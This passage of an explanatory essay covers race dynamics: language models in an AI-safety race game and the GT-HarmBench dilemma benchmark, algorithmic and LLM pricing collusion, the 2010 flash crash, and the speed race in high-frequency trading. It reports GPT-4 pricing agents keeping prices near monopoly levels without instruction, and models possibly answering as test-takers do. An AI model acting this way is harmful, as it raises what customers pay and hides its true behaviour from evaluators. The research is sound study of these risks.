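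The difference between 64 and 56 percent in the last column is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Domingos and Han ran the three versions in different months with different groups of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version but 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for such differences and for the influence of paired players on each other.

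### Copying a rival and falling behind

The data did not support Domingos and Han's main predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival. If the rival had just been unsafe, a player's odds of being unsafe in the next round were more than twice as high, after accounting for the player's own last choice and position in the race. People who were unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later, but this link was weaker.

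Some of the apparent copying may have another cause, because two players influence each other from the start and a rival's last move partly reflects the player's own earlier moves. When Domingos and Han also gave each pair its own general level of unsafe play in the analysis, the link between a player's move and the rival's last move fell by about half and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Copying is still plausible, because people often reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

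The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from rounds that followed a safe choice by both players, where each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely than trailing players to be unsafe again. In the simpler analysis that doesn't separate these cases, leaders were slightly more likely to be unsafe, although the difference could be chance.

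Unsafe choices put people ahead, so many of the leaders were inclined to be unsafe anyway. This could hide an effect of falling behind on people's choices. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

The experiment shows that people with no grudge against each other, and no chance to talk, often choose the risky option even when both would earn more points if both held back. It can't show how much of this is due to competition, because nobody played without a rival. As in Han's earlier model, one player's setback did not affect the other's points. The experimenters chose the payoffs, so the results are not evidence that AI developers face similar ones.

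### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same race, several of them small, cheap versions. Each model played against a copy of itself.

In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices among the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that, at 54 percent, but its choices depended much less on its rival's last move than people's did. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the unsafe option only 22 percent of the time, but its rival's last move was the best predictor of its choices, as it was for people.

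The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time in all three versions. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and unsafe 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it was also safe when the maximum was 60 percent. Two copies of it would therefore reach the better of the two joint outcomes in every row of the table. This is much easier against a copy, though, because a copy of a model that acts safely is likely to act safely too.

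A sentence in the prompt could affect how models played more than anything in the game. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, though, taste for risk was almost unrelated to unsafe play. A company that used such a model to make decisions might change its conduct a great deal by rewording an instruction.

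It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended partly on which letter stood for which word. Larger models such as Claude Opus 5 may not fail in these ways. But a model that can't keep track of the race isn't responding to the payoffs in the way game theory assumes, even if its choices look sensible.

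Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in groups of three, four and five. By the game's formulas, everyone would do better if all were safe once the maximum risk exceeds 13 percent with two players, or 33 percent with five. The threshold rises because each player still pays the full cost of safety but gets a smaller share of the prize.

GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time in groups of three, 27 percent in groups of four and 22 percent in groups of five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time across these group sizes. In groups of five with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it was unsafe 85 percent of the time, even though five players who are always unsafe can expect fewer than 3 points each, compared with 18 if all are safe. These figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the round payoffs and prompt length also changed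 with group size.

The effect of falling behind is also hard to measure from these groups. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reverses because frequent unsafe play puts a company in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

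### Dilemmas told as stories

*GT-HarmBench* tests models on 1,535 short stories. GPT-5.1 wrote them from a public list of AI risks and gave each story the payoffs of a standard game. In one prisoner's dilemma, two companies must each decide whether to finish checking an AI system for managing power grids before releasing it. A model chooses separately for each side, and succeeds if the two choices give the highest total payoff.

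Fifteen models succeeded in 61 percent of cases on average. The other 39 percent included failures to settle on a common technical standard, so not all the failures were harmful in the same sense. The table shows the rates for the three most relevant games.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
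| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as theory predicts for a self-interested player who trusts others. It succeeded in 85 percent of the stag hunts but only 18 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 31 percent of the stag hunts and 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. It held back more often when restraint was against its side's interest, so the payoffs alone can't explain its choices.

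The models' choices depend heavily on how a story presents the payoffs. Adding explicit numbers to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. When the models saw prisoner's dilemmas as bare numbers, both sides defected about 91 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they read the stories. *CoopEval* (2026), which also uses abstract payoffs, found that recent models consistently defect when they play such games once.

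These results are less contradictory than they look. A story about autonomous weapons brings to mind victims whose harm the two players' payoffs may not include. If a model's choices give weight to that harm, its payoffs differ from those in the table, and it may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The model may also be giving the answer expected of a well-behaved assistant. The models' written reasoning showed signs of test awareness in fewer than 1 percent of samples, but that reasoning may leave out things that affect the answer.

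*GT-HarmBench* also tested remedies by adding a few sentences to each story. In one version, a respected mediator recommended the cooperative choice, which raised the success rate by 31 points. In another, the rival had signed a binding contract to cooperate, which raised it by only 3 points. But contracts were among the most effective remedies in *CoopEval*, probably because they changed the payoffs by making payments depend on what the players did. A contract that binds only the rival assures a player that the rival will cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma the player still does better by defecting.

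In chicken, such assurance raised collisions from 6 to 38 percent. Each side learned that the other had promised to give way, and models often responded by pressing ahead, as the theory of the game predicts.

### Simulation games with informed players

Two-choice games leave out the spies, elections and negotiations involved in real AI policy. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Teams usually played the United States, China and two technology companies. On each turn they divided their research effort and chose policies, some in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

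When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to wait. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few other games, the losing side attacked the leading side to stop it.

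The games are a useful illustration of how people who understand the danger can still race. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the players' behavior, because in at least 39 of the 43 games some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences where most people were already worried about AI.

The games are much weaker as evidence of what real developers would do. Each team had conditions for winning, and a simulated catastrophe had no consequences for the players outside the game. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to benefit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Three of the four authors ran the sessions themselves, and much of the evidence is their recollection because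 they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

The players were also acting a part, so someone who races while playing Microsoft shows how they expect Microsoft to behave, which may differ from what its managers would choose. Those expectations can still matter, because people who go on to work in AI policy may be less willing to trust a real agreement if the game convinces them that every agreement will fail.

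## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Some shops and petrol stations already let software set their prices. Economists worry that this software may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to.

The best-known demonstration is a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and customers tend to choose the cheaper one. If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If these were the only two prices, the demand formula would give a firm the following profits per hundred potential customers:

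| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.92** | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperative choice is to charge the high price rather than to be careful. Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high if each expects a price cut to start a price war. The simulation tests whether programs can learn to do this by trial and error.

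### How the programs learn

Each firm's program used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning from experience. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last period, and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit from charging the column's price next and the best prices afterwards, with later profits discounted.

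After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next row).

Here α is the speed of learning (0.15 in the main simulation) and δ is the weight on the next period (0.95). The program picks prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. Otherwise, it picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row.

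Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78. Each earns 32.3 per period, which would be worth 646 if it continued forever. One program's estimate for cutting its price to 1.66 is 650, so it makes the cut and earns 35.2. If the rival tends to respond to a cut with a low price, the best estimate in the next row might be only 610. The new estimate for the cut is then 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (35.2 + 0.95 × 610), or about 645. This is less than 646, so the next time both prices are at 1.78, the program will keep its price there.

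The rival updates its table by the same rule. If low prices have earned it more than high ones after a price cut, it will respond to the next cut with a low price too. Neither program contains an instruction to retaliate, and they don't communicate.

Profits ended up between 70 and 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main simulation the figure was 85 percent. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

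Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

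### Whether the programs really punish

High prices could also come from poor learning. A program that has rarely tried undercutting may not have discovered that it is profitable. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits stayed close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory and so could not retaliate. With δ at 0.35, which made future price wars matter little, profits rose only 16 percent of the way to the monopoly level. After a small forced price cut, both programs also went below the reduced price before recovering, which looks more like a price war than a drift back to normal.

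Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way to the monopoly level, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when the researchers forced one program to *raise* its price, the other lowered its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a cut. In nine pairs out of ten, prices would return to the same point or the same cycle whatever the starting prices. The return of prices to their earlier level after a cut is therefore weak evidence of a strategy of punishing cuts.

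Their more damaging result is that a firm could raise its discounted profits by 17.5 percent on average by following the best long-term plan against its rival's trained program. At least one firm could gain in all but one pair. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in a Nash equilibrium and that the rest were close to one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only single departures from the usual prices, whereas their plans can depart repeatedly. They also trained most of their programs for a fixed period, rather than until behaviour settled. In five pairs that they trained until it settled, the gain was still 10.4 percent.

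They suggest that the programs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, like the two labs that race because both overestimate T. Each program has stopped experimenting, so it never tries the plan that would earn more.

The evidence that programs learn to punish price cuts is somewhat better for a different algorithm. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made one-period cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. In the others, the gain from such a cut was typically a few hundredths of a percent. This answers the complaint that the programs overlook large and obvious gains. A longer plan might still be profitable, but customers pay the high prices whether or not the programs are missing such gains.

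### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell at a time. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years if prices changed every few minutes. Frick's algorithm can reach high prices within 50,000 periods, which is still a long time for most shops.

A firm could first train its program in a simulation, but the cooperation it learns there doesn't transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, profits fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing partners, and prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, also reports that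 collusion broke down when researchers moved trained programs from training to the market.

The results also depend on the program's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs price competitively if they also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge, using the profits those prices would have earned. Other researchers found no collusion when Q-learning programs kept experimenting enough. But some very simple algorithms reach high prices with no means of punishing anyone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations therefore show that independent programs can keep prices high, but not how often this happens.

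### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied petrol stations in Germany, where they must report their prices to a public database. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it, so the researchers had to use the prices to infer which ones had.

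They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviors had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy the software because it expects a good year, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. To address this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for support from headquarters. Such support makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects.

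Assad and the same co-authors reported the first results in a 2020 draft. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the later, larger estimates in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For small markets, these estimates cover places with three stations as well as two.

| Stations | Change in margins, 2020 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 9% | about 15% |
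| No local competitor | None | None |
| Small market, only some adopt | None | None |
| Small market, all adopt | 28% | almost 40% |

This pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. Stations with no competitor should also benefit from knowing when drivers will pay more, but their margins didn't rise. Another change by headquarters, such as a new general pricing policy for the brand, would probably have affected these stations too. Where all stations adopted pricing algorithms, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

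It is less clear that the programs learned this independently. The researchers couldn't see which software each station used. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies cartels, notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competitors use the same program, its supplier might coordinate their prices, or the program might set prices the same way for all of them. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand had behaved anticompetitively.

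### Language models that set prices

Large language models don't need long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for the firms in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also an AI model.

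Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. One included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and it led to profits close to the monopoly level. The other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices and profits than the first. A shop owner choosing between these prompts would probably not realise that the choice affects how much customers pay.

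To test whether the models' notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Avoiding price wars therefore seems to be part of why the models kept prices high, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war.

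The actual retaliation was mild. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, a ten-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of only about one cent by the other in the next period. The models may avoid price cuts because their training data contains many warnings about price wars, rather than because they have learned that this rival will start one. Fish and colleagues say nobody yet knows what in the training causes this caution.

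In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In follow-up work, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. *Institutional AI* builds on a related experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and divided the markets among themselves without communicating.

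These results make slow learning a weaker objection than it was in 2020. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun using generative AI for pricing. They also describe a merchant who has no wish to fix prices, asks ChatGPT whether it would collude, and receives the answer no. Several such merchants could act in good faith and still end up with prices that hurt their customers.

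### An escape for the sellers

High algorithmic prices don't fit the formal definition of a structural risk, because the firms gain from them. They resemble one in that the merchants act in good faith and nothing malfunctions. In Calvano's market, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the two firms' combined profit by 22.9 per hundred potential customers and lowers consumer surplus, the usual measure of what buyers gain from a purchase, by 38.8.

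If customers count as players, neither the competitive price of 1.47 nor the monopoly price of 1.92 is Pareto-inferior to the other, because a change in either direction makes someone worse off. The competitive price is Pareto-inferior if only the firms count, since each firm earns 22.3 at that price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. The programs have helped the firms escape a prisoner's dilemma at the customers' expense. In theory, customers could pay each firm 15 to charge 1.47 instead of 1.92, which would leave everyone better off, but thousands of separate customers have no practical way to make such a deal.

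The other conditions are also in doubt. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, the high prices in most simulations are not a Nash equilibrium. The condition about cause is easier to meet, but AI has the opposite effect here from its effect in the two-lab game. Pricing software can make restraint easier by making it less profitable to undercut, because a rival's program detects a price cut and responds before the cut has won many customers.

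Pricing is therefore good evidence for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader claim that well-meaning people can cause harm with AI that works as its makers intended. It is poor evidence that AI traps competitors in races they would all like to leave, and it doesn't fit the idea that no single participant could have prevented the harm. In the German markets with two stations, margins didn't rise when only one adopted the software, so one refusal might have been enough to protect drivers.

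It also doesn't follow that AI would help rival labs hold back. Petrol stations can see each other's prices and respond many times a day, and a mistake costs them little. But labs can hide their progress for months, and might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

Cooperation among the players can harm everyone else, as with the shops that would rather close on Sundays. Labs that trust each other could agree to test their products properly, but they could also agree to keep prices high. Anyone who proposes cooperation as the remedy for a race should therefore ask what the labs would cooperate on and whom the agreement would harm outside it.

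### Where there is no agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices are generally lawful if firms reach them without communicating, even when independent programs set them. The American cases so far have all alleged some form of agreement, often through a shared software supplier. Clark and Ershov say that in most countries a firm would not break the law just by independently adopting pricing software.

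American enforcement continued on that basis in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents. A federal court also let a group of states proceed with their own claims. In June, California drivers filed a proposed class action against companies including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, alleging that they had used an AI pricing tool to inflate petrol prices (PYMNTS, *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing*, 2026).

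Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in May that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the warning doesn't make it illegal for two independent programs to arrive at high prices. Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts. Regulators could look for these by testing a program in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. But *Learning to Charge More* argues that such tests can miss programs that keep prices high without punishing anyone.

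A ban on pricing software would also remove some benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that the software can make rents fall faster in a downturn. In some models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

Antitrust law also limits what AI developers can agree on. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out.

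## Flash crashes and the speed race in finance

Trading programs act far faster than the software that sets petrol prices, and their owners compete over millionths of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour while such programs did much of the trading. This "flash crash" and the race among trading firms to be fastest are different kinds of evidence, though people often mention them together. A half-hour breakdown isn't obviously an equilibrium, but the race has gone on for years and looks much more like one.

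### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been falling all day, partly because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, which the media identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned.

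The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces the central passage of their report, which describes how the company sold. The company's program aimed to supply 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and on 6 May it finished selling in 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

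Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If short-term traders then pass those contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even if no one new wants to keep them.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often and rarely hold a position for long, at first bought about 3,300 more contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Then, in 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

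Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, gives the number of contracts that buyers were offering to take:

| Time | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | about 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 p.m. | about 1,000 |

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. By then the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. It rose 6.4 percent in the next 23 minutes, even though the mutual fund company sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. Some shares reached their lowest prices later. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

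Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the 16 most active high-frequency traders managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the earlier days, never holding more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Together with the slower market makers, who also make money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers, they never held more than 6,000. During the fall, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building theirs bought. These intermediaries could not have absorbed that difference without behaving very differently from usual.

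### A trader in London

In 2010 Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders they intend to cancel, to make other traders think more people want to buy or sell than really do.

According to a court order, Sarao's program offered from about $170 million to over $200 million of E-mini contracts on the day of the crash, or 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the market. The program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts, Hedgeweek reports. It cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. James Moser, who supervised the original investigators, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that they had the data to see this but were not looking for spoofing.

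Sarao admitted in a 2016 settlement with the CFTC that he had manipulated the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May. He later helped the government identify other cheats, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's admission doesn't settle whether he caused the crash, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that he did. Sarao kept his sell orders well above the current price so that nobody would accept them, and Aldrich and colleagues found that orders so far from the price have almost no effect on where it goes next. They think the nervous market and the mutual fund's sale are enough to explain the fall. But they couldn't see the other firms' programs, so they couldn't rule out that some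 of them reacted to Sarao's orders by leaving the market.

Sarao's role matters for the condition that no player wants the harm. He meant to deceive other traders, but small price movements were enough for his purpose, and he would have had them without the crash. If his orders did contribute, one dishonest trader with roughly $200 million of fake orders helped to erase hundreds of billions of dollars of share value for a few minutes. That would be misuse, but it would also be a sign that the market had become fragile for reasons unrelated to him.

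### Whether a crash can be an equilibrium

The mutual fund company's choice doesn't look like a best response to what others were doing. It could have sold more slowly, as it had before, and would probably have got better prices. An outcome that depends on such a mistake is not a Nash equilibrium.

The buyers who disappeared are harder to explain as players in a game. A firm that buys during a sudden fall makes money if other buyers stay, because the price soon recovers. If the others leave, the firm may be stuck with contracts that keep losing value. Each firm would stay if the rest did and leave if they left, as in a stag hunt. But in interviews with the SEC, firms mostly gave other reasons for leaving. Their programs had hit preset limits on losses or holdings, or they suspected that the prices on their screens were errors. Berman was struck that nobody spent a mere $25 million on Procter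 & Gamble shares at a 23 percent discount, when the price rose more than 25 percent within minutes of its low. Those who stayed out passed up a large profit, which suggests confusion more than a considered response to rivals.

A better argument is that the crash resulted from an equilibrium. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which standing ready to buy all day costs money. Each market maker therefore keeps only enough capacity for normal days, and an unusually large sale overwhelms all of them. Thin reserves are the lasting equilibrium, and a crash occasionally follows. The two-lab game has the same form, because in equilibrium both labs are fast, and a disaster might follow.

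The intermediaries' small holdings in 2010 fit this model. Showing that thin reserves were Pareto-inferior is harder, because deeper reserves would have cost money every day to prevent a rare event, and the 2010 crash was over by 3:08 p.m.

The trading pause is some evidence that coordination was part of the problem. For five seconds, the exchange accepted orders without carrying them out. It then matched the waiting orders in a single auction, so buyers could return together. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation for the recovery, which is that traders learned which prices to ignore. Published prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later during the fall, and the recovery began just after the system started to label the late ones as delayed.

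### The race to be first

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) give a clearer case of a trap in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They trace the race for speed to a rule most exchanges share, under which trading is continuous and the exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive.

Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share for $10.01, and the E-mini in Chicago then jumps, so everyone can see the share is now worth $10.06. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while four rivals send orders to accept it. If all five are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in five. The rest of the time, a rival makes 5 cents by *sniping*, or trading against a price before its owner can change it. The market maker therefore loses 4 cents on average, even though it did nothing foolish and the news was public. To cover such losses, market makers leave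 a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, and ordinary investors pay for it.

Now suppose that sniping and avoiding it are worth $10 million a year to two trading firms, which split the money equally if they are equally fast. A better connection costs $3 million a year, and a firm that is alone in having one gets the whole prize. In millions of dollars, with firm A's payoff first:

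| | Firm B slow | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slow** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Firm A fast** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms pay for the connection, and neither gains any speed over the other. A third firm could enter, pay its $3 million and still make a small profit, but a fourth would lose money. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms spend the entire prize on speed.

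The profit from being first doesn't shrink as the firms get faster, because a lead of a millionth of a second earns as much as a lead of a tenth. Budish and colleagues looked at moments when the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index diverged. In 2005 the typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second, and by 2011 it lasted 7, but the profit on each contract had hardly changed. Meanwhile, one company had spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between New York and Chicago from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second.

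If all the firms agreed to stay slow, they would each keep the $3 million, but investors would gain nothing, even though their loss has the same origin as the firms' trap. Somebody would still be first to reach an outdated price, so market makers would still have to charge for that risk.

### How much the race costs

Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) could also identify the losers, because they obtained the messages that traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late to succeed.

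Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute, most often lasting between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

A typical race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that, across the market, the races work like a tax of half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading with market makers by 17 percent. If other stock markets resemble London, the races would be worth around $5 billion a year worldwide. That is the size of the prize, which would equal what firms spend on speed only if competition used up all of it, as it does in the model.

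The E-mini data also contain signs of sniping. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at trades in which the buyer accepted the lowest price on offer. On the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of these purchases overall, but 58 percent of the last 100 before the lowest price rose and 15 percent of the first 100 afterwards. They were evidently good at buying just before a price rise, but the data don't show whether they did so by reacting quickly to public news, as in sniping, or by predicting other traders' orders.

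The speed race fits the formal definition better than the crash does. Nobody in it wants to hurt anyone, no firm can gain by dropping out, and the firms would all be better off if they all spent less. But the race isn't very dangerous. Like two labs that spend too much on advertising, the firms mostly waste money, unless the race also makes crashes more likely.

Kirilenko and colleagues argued in a 2014 draft of their paper that if fast firms keep beating slower market makers to each price change, the slower ones will protect themselves by holding less, which leaves the market less able to absorb a large sale. They could not measure this effect because the CFTC had closed its data to academic researchers. The published version does not make this claim.

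### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges use *frequent batch auctions*, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price.

In the share example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the interval ended. If it didn't, the four rivals would all want to buy a share worth $10.06, and arriving first would give none of them priority. They would have to outbid each other, so the price would rise to nearly $10.06 and the market maker would lose almost nothing. A firm whose connection was a thousandth of a second faster would benefit only from news that arrived in the last thousandth of a second or so of the interval, which is about 1 percent of the time.

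Batching therefore changes the payoffs and doesn't require the firms to trust each other. The connection costs $3 million and gains a firm half the prize, so once batching cuts the prize below $6 million, each firm does better by staying slow, whatever its rival does. Budish and colleagues also told the CFTC that with batching, market makers would offer to trade more at each price, which should make small flash crashes less likely.

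Firms might still oppose the change. If it removed the prize completely, each firm would lose the $2 million it makes from the race, so they would prefer a truce that left the prize intact. Exchanges also profit from the race by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own.

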